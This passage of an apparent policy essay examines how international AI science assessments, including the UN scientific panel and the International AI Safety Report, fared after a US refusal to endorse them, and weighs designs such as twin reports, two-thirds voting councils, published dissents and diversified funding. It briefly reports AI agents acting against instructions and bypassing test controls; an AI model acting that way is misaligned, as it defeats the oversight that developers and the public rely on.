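In September 2026 Bengio, the UN Panel's co-chair, addressed the Security Council, a more prominent audience than either assessment had reached before. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* warned that agents from leading companies had recently acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". He asked for science independent of the companies, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

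He also went well beyond the evidence by saying that governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require developers to carry liability insurance. In July he had refused to recommend even an international body to examine new models.

Bengio is entitled to his own opinions, but few listeners will separate them from the two assessments he leads. An American official who saw the panel as a first step towards regulation can now quote its co-chair calling for regulation. This could make it harder to persuade a government that already distrusts the panel's findings, though it does not make them less accurate.

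A larger audience may also be temporary. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Global Dialogue. One speaker in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks.

### Why ten months is too short to tell

The Safety Report had so few clear uses before the refusal that a decline would be hard to detect. The first full edition had two in about a year, both in California. If such uses occur at random at an average rate of two a year, there would be about a 19% chance of seeing none in the following ten months even if the refusal changed nothing. An apparent drop, or one or two new uses, would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the refusal did harm.

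Other events also changed how much attention governments paid to AI. The agent incidents of the summer were followed by the panel's brief, the demands in Congress and alarming coverage such as IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). If the refusal had cut interest in the assessments by a tenth while the incidents doubled it, interest would still have risen by 80%, and observers might conclude that the refusal had done no harm.

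Some effects would be hard to detect even over a longer period. An official might decide not to circulate the report because the United States had not signed it, or a writer might soften a passage in the hope of bringing the country back. Interviews with officials and comparisons of drafts could reveal some of this, but the Safety Report's drafts, unlike the IPCC's, are not public.

### Symbolic, or a problem for later agreements?

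There is a strong case that the refusal was largely symbolic. Being listed would have committed the United States to very little, and its absence did not delay the report or change who wrote it. Bengio regretted the decision because, in his view, the more countries agree about the evidence, the better. But shortly before the New Delhi summit, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that he foresaw no treaties there and that "international coordination can be informal". Officials can coordinate informally using a report that their government has not signed.

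The opposite view is that governments will eventually want rules on the most dangerous systems, and that these rules will have little effect without the United States, where most of those systems are. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any international forum's prospects. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses a freely available model.

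Negotiators on such a problem would need an account of the facts that both sides trust. The United States could offer its own test results, but China would have good reason to suspect them, since it cannot check results that Washington keeps secret. American negotiators had the same difficulty in the ozone talks, when the European side relied on its manufacturers' figures. A shared assessment could help. China has supported two such assessments that the United States has not.

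The missing signature accounts for only a small part of this harm, because listing the United States would not have bound its negotiators to any finding. The policy behind the refusal matters more, but that policy has not stopped the administration from agreeing to a dialogue on AI with China.

The lack of shared science may not be the main obstacle either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for more research on managing risk but does not claim that scientific progress is the main bottleneck. It expresses concern that some incidents will continue even though developers could avoid them with established methods. The United States and China could agree to require some of those methods without first agreeing on every finding in a long report. But if their dialogue turns to a particular incident or a disputed test, they will have to decide whose account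 to believe, and so far only China supports the existing independent accounts.

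## How could an assessment be designed to withstand a refusal?

The simplest way to protect an assessment from a refusal is to give governments little say over it, but then their support means less. Two groups of researchers proposed ways to avoid this tradeoff before the United States had refused to support either AI assessment. One group would split the work between two reports, and the other would let governments vote on a single report without giving any of them a veto.

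### One slow report and one fast one

Pouget and colleagues developed their proposal after a workshop in July 2024. They concluded that no single institution could satisfy everyone, partly because involving more governments wins political support but slows the work.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would spend several years on a broad report covering benefits as well as risks, which governments would shape and approve much as they do at the IPCC. Another organisation would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions.

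The yearly report could continue even if the country with the most AI developers stayed out. The UN report would be more vulnerable. A hostile government could take part and delay it, because an IPCC-style text needs consensus, or could leave and remove much of the political support that justified the slow process.

The yearly report would still need a host that could withstand a refusal. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates but called the ratings only a first indication.

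| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

"Robust" means that disputes among the host's members or funders do not distort its work. The network of institutes got the best rating because its members were few, friendly and mostly concerned with technical questions. That rating now looks optimistic because the United States was one of those members and was about to lead a summit on setting up the network.

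The OECD could be a worse host than the present arrangement. Its 38 member governments, including the United States, generally decide by consensus, and China is not a member. The International Science Council is a nongovernmental body whose members include the US National Academies, so American scientists would still be represented whatever the US government did. Of the three, it looks best able to survive an American refusal, but it raises money project by project and might have less influence with AI companies than a government body.

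An assessment that withstood a refusal might still not influence governments. The council's Antarctic committee has produced solid findings on climate change in Antarctica, yet governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

### What governments built instead

The UN Panel reports every year and no government approves its text, so it resembles the fast report in the plan more than the slow one. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a scientist-led process at the UN because they thought it might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the political support that the UN can offer. But they added that if the world could have only one process, a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most workable.

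The result is two expert-led reports and no government-approved one. Neither report needed American agreement, which helps explain why the American refusals did so little visible damage. Nobody has yet tried to produce the government-approved report, the part of the plan that a refusal would have hurt most.

The UN has a political track, but governments do not check the panel's findings there. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the panel as "explicitly non-political" and the Global Dialogue as the political side. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will lead the 2027 talks on "common understandings". A government could join or refuse such an understanding whether or not it accepts the panel's findings.

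Governments may gain some influence over which questions the panel studies. In their July report, published by the United Nations, the members wrote that the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If the United States stays away, other countries will set those tasks.

The two reports are also less separate than the plan intended. Pouget and colleagues favoured sharing some advisers and staff, but they warned the UN against relying only on the other report for information on advanced AI. Two reports are a good safeguard only if the same problem is unlikely to affect both. Bengio leads both, so a government that distrusts him has a reason to dismiss them together.

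### A council that votes

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wanted to keep governments inside a single UN panel. They wrote for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which proposed a council of 40 states. The General Assembly did not create that council.

Under the proposal, the Assembly would elect the council for three-year terms, and a committee of experts with no current ties to governments or industry would draft the yearly report. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. The council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds vote. Any member could record its disagreement in a footnote, similar to the reservations that states attach to treaties.

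A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes, so a government that wanted to delete a sentence would have to persuade 26 others. At the IPCC, it may only have to keep objecting until the others run out of time. Morse and colleagues chose the two-thirds rule partly because a yearly report leaves no time for IPCC-style bargaining.

The weak point is the final vote. Fourteen of the 40 states could not change a sentence, but they could bargain for changes by withholding approval from the whole report. The proposal does not specify what would happen to a report that fell short of 27 votes. Blocs of that relative size exist. When the General Assembly's Second Committee voted on Russia's AI resolution in November 2026, 57 of the 136 countries that took a side (42%) voted against it, a larger share than 14 of 40 (35%).

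To limit the damage from a refusal, four working groups would release their own reports as preliminary drafts before the council voted on the annual report. The findings would then be public even if a bloc stopped the official summary.

These rules work better for a government that disagrees than for one that stays away. Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries to always have seats, because leaving them out "would significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy". A leading country that refused its seat would presumably do similar harm. If the United States stayed away, the other 39 members could still approve the report with 26 votes, but it would have no American footnote showing which findings the United States disputed.

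### One large dissenter under three rules

Suppose a draft states that current safeguards cannot reliably control AI agents. On a council of 40 governments, 39 accept the sentence, but the government of the country with the most AI developers wants it removed.

| Rule | Can the dissenter remove the sentence? | What readers learn about governments | What happens if the dissenter stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
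| Unanimity | Yes, by refusing to approve the text | All 40 accept whatever is left | The other 39 can keep the sentence |
| Two-thirds | Only with 26 allies | 39 accept the sentence, one does not | The sentence stays, with no footnote |
| No vote | No, the experts decide | Nothing | The text does not change |

A unanimity rule gives one determined government more power than any other decision rule, and the problem grows with the number of members. If each government independently had a 2% chance of objecting to any given sentence, about 45% of sentences would get through a council of 40 without an objection. With 195 members, as in the IPCC, only about 2% would. In practice, governments tend to object in groups, so more sentences would pass. Even so, a large body that works by consensus depends on governments choosing not to press most of their objections.

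Without a vote, the dissenter cannot block anything, but the other 39 governments have not committed to anything either. Of the three rules, only two-thirds voting both keeps the disputed sentence and shows how many governments accept it. That could be useful in a negotiation, but having no vote is safer for an early warning, which has to come out quickly.

No voting rule can make an outvoted country act. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that UN resolutions on AI will be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulls back. This is a strong objection to relying on the UN for rules. It is a weaker objection to an assessment, which can be accurate and useful to other countries whether or not the United States complies with any UN rules.

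### Money and people

An assessment with several funders is less vulnerable to the loss of any one of them. If five donors paid equal shares and one left, the assessment would lose a fifth of its budget. Britain pays for the writing of the Safety Report, so more donors would protect it mainly against a British withdrawal, which would do far more harm than the American refusal has done.

Having many donors is not enough, because they can all give less at once. The IPCC has dozens of donors and still had to appeal for money in July 2025. Its secretariat saved money through measures that included cutting staff travel, holding meetings back to back and freezing a vacant post (IPCC, 2026). The UN Panel's funding was even less certain at the start. When a journalist asked how a UN with no money would support it, Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according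 to a United Nations transcript.

Extra donors also cannot replace an experienced staff, and whoever supplies the staff gains influence. Hughes writes that nearly all the IPCC's technical support was once based at the institutions of co-chairs from rich countries, so their scientific outlook and research networks came to dominate the reports.

If academies and universities can nominate authors, an assessment can still recruit scientists from a country whose government refuses to take part. American scientists have joined the IPCC this way since their government stopped nominating them. The UN Panel's open call let individuals apply from the start, and two Americans became members although their government voted against the list.

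These routes also help scientists whose governments are merely disorganised. Hughes reports that only about half of the IPCC's contacts in developing countries nominated anyone for its fourth assessment, compared with over 90% in developed countries. Some scientists from developing countries got in through an international organisation or another country's government.

However, a university cannot speak for a state. Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies* reports that after the United States left the IPCC, Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists said individual scientists might still contribute, but the country could no longer help guide the assessments.

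### Data from companies

For AI, a direct agreement with the developers is probably worth more than any of these safeguards. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect test results, figures on model use and evidence of harm, then combine the data and remove sensitive details before passing it to assessors. Companies might cooperate if the law required them to report, or protected them from some of the consequences of being candid.

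Pouget and colleagues thought that government AI safety institutes could act as the intermediary. If the United States stays out, the intermediary would have to be based elsewhere, perhaps at Britain's AI Security Institute.

An agreement with a company would not protect the data from US government interference. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. An agreement also would not cover what officials learn from their own classified tests.

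Morse and colleagues proposed a council of companies that would meet the experts at least three times a year and could add its own footnotes to the report if its members agreed unanimously. The IPCC's history is a reason to keep such a council out of any session where governments negotiate the text. Business and environmental groups could once speak during the IPCC's line-by-line approval, but governments restricted this at a session in 1995. Hughes writes that contacts between an American industry group and the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations appeared to be slowing progress at that session.

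### Published dissents and short updates

A published dissent lets a government object without leaving the assessment and lets readers judge the objection. It also means the writers do not have to weaken the main text to keep everyone's agreement. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to go further by explaining what counts as consensus, how it handles minority views and what evidence supports each side of a dispute.

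A hostile government could attach a footnote to every page. A panel could reduce this risk by requiring each dissent to cite evidence. It could also print objections from countries that have refused to take part, which would fill the gap in the Oxford proposal. But footnotes cannot replace agreement when negotiators need a fact that both sides accept.

Short updates keep an assessment current and make each refusal less important. If new briefs appear every few months, a government that stays out of one has several more chances to contribute within the year, instead of having to wait for the next yearly report.

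Writing a brief quickly leaves less time for review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a sensible precaution in its brief on the Hugging Face incident by separating what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. Other quick briefs could do the same, though no update can replace data that companies don't share.

### Does planning for a refusal encourage one?

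All these safeguards help an assessment do without a major state, but critics could reasonably worry that they also make it easier for the state to leave. Hughes argues that the people who must act on findings should help to produce them. Oweke warns that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policymakers. Once a body has replaced a country's money and experts, it also has less reason to make the changes that might bring the country back.

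Whether the worry is justified depends on why a state would leave. In an invented example, one state values the reports at 4 points and loses 2 by taking part. Another state wants the reports stopped because they harm it by 4 points. If it takes part, it can soften them and lose only 3 points in total, including the effort.

| | If the body would collapse without it | If the body would survive without it |
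|---|---|---|
| Supporter stays | +2 | +2 |
| Supporter leaves | 0 | +4 |
| Opponent stays | −3 | −3 |
| Opponent leaves | 0 | −4 |

The critics are right that a state that supports the assessment does better by leaving the work to others if the reports will appear anyway. But they are wrong about a state that opposes it. Such a state does best by leaving if its departure would destroy the body. If the body can survive, an opponent that leaves only loses its influence.

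The American government has behaved more like an opponent of the UN Panel. If the panel had been fragile, the refusal would have been effective, and the government could have used the threat of another in later negotiations. The IPCC's experience also supports designing an assessment to withstand a refusal, since the United States left the IPCC after decades of deep involvement.

But the opponent in the example stays only because taking part lets it soften the text. It would gain little by staying in an assessment where independent experts decide everything. A right to publish dissents would give it a modest reason to take part without letting it delete anything.

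Making it easy to return would help with both kinds of state. A country should be able to come back by nominating an expert, without a vote and without paying for the years it missed. The Safety Report's team could also keep sending drafts to American officials, who commented on the last edition even though their government would not endorse it.
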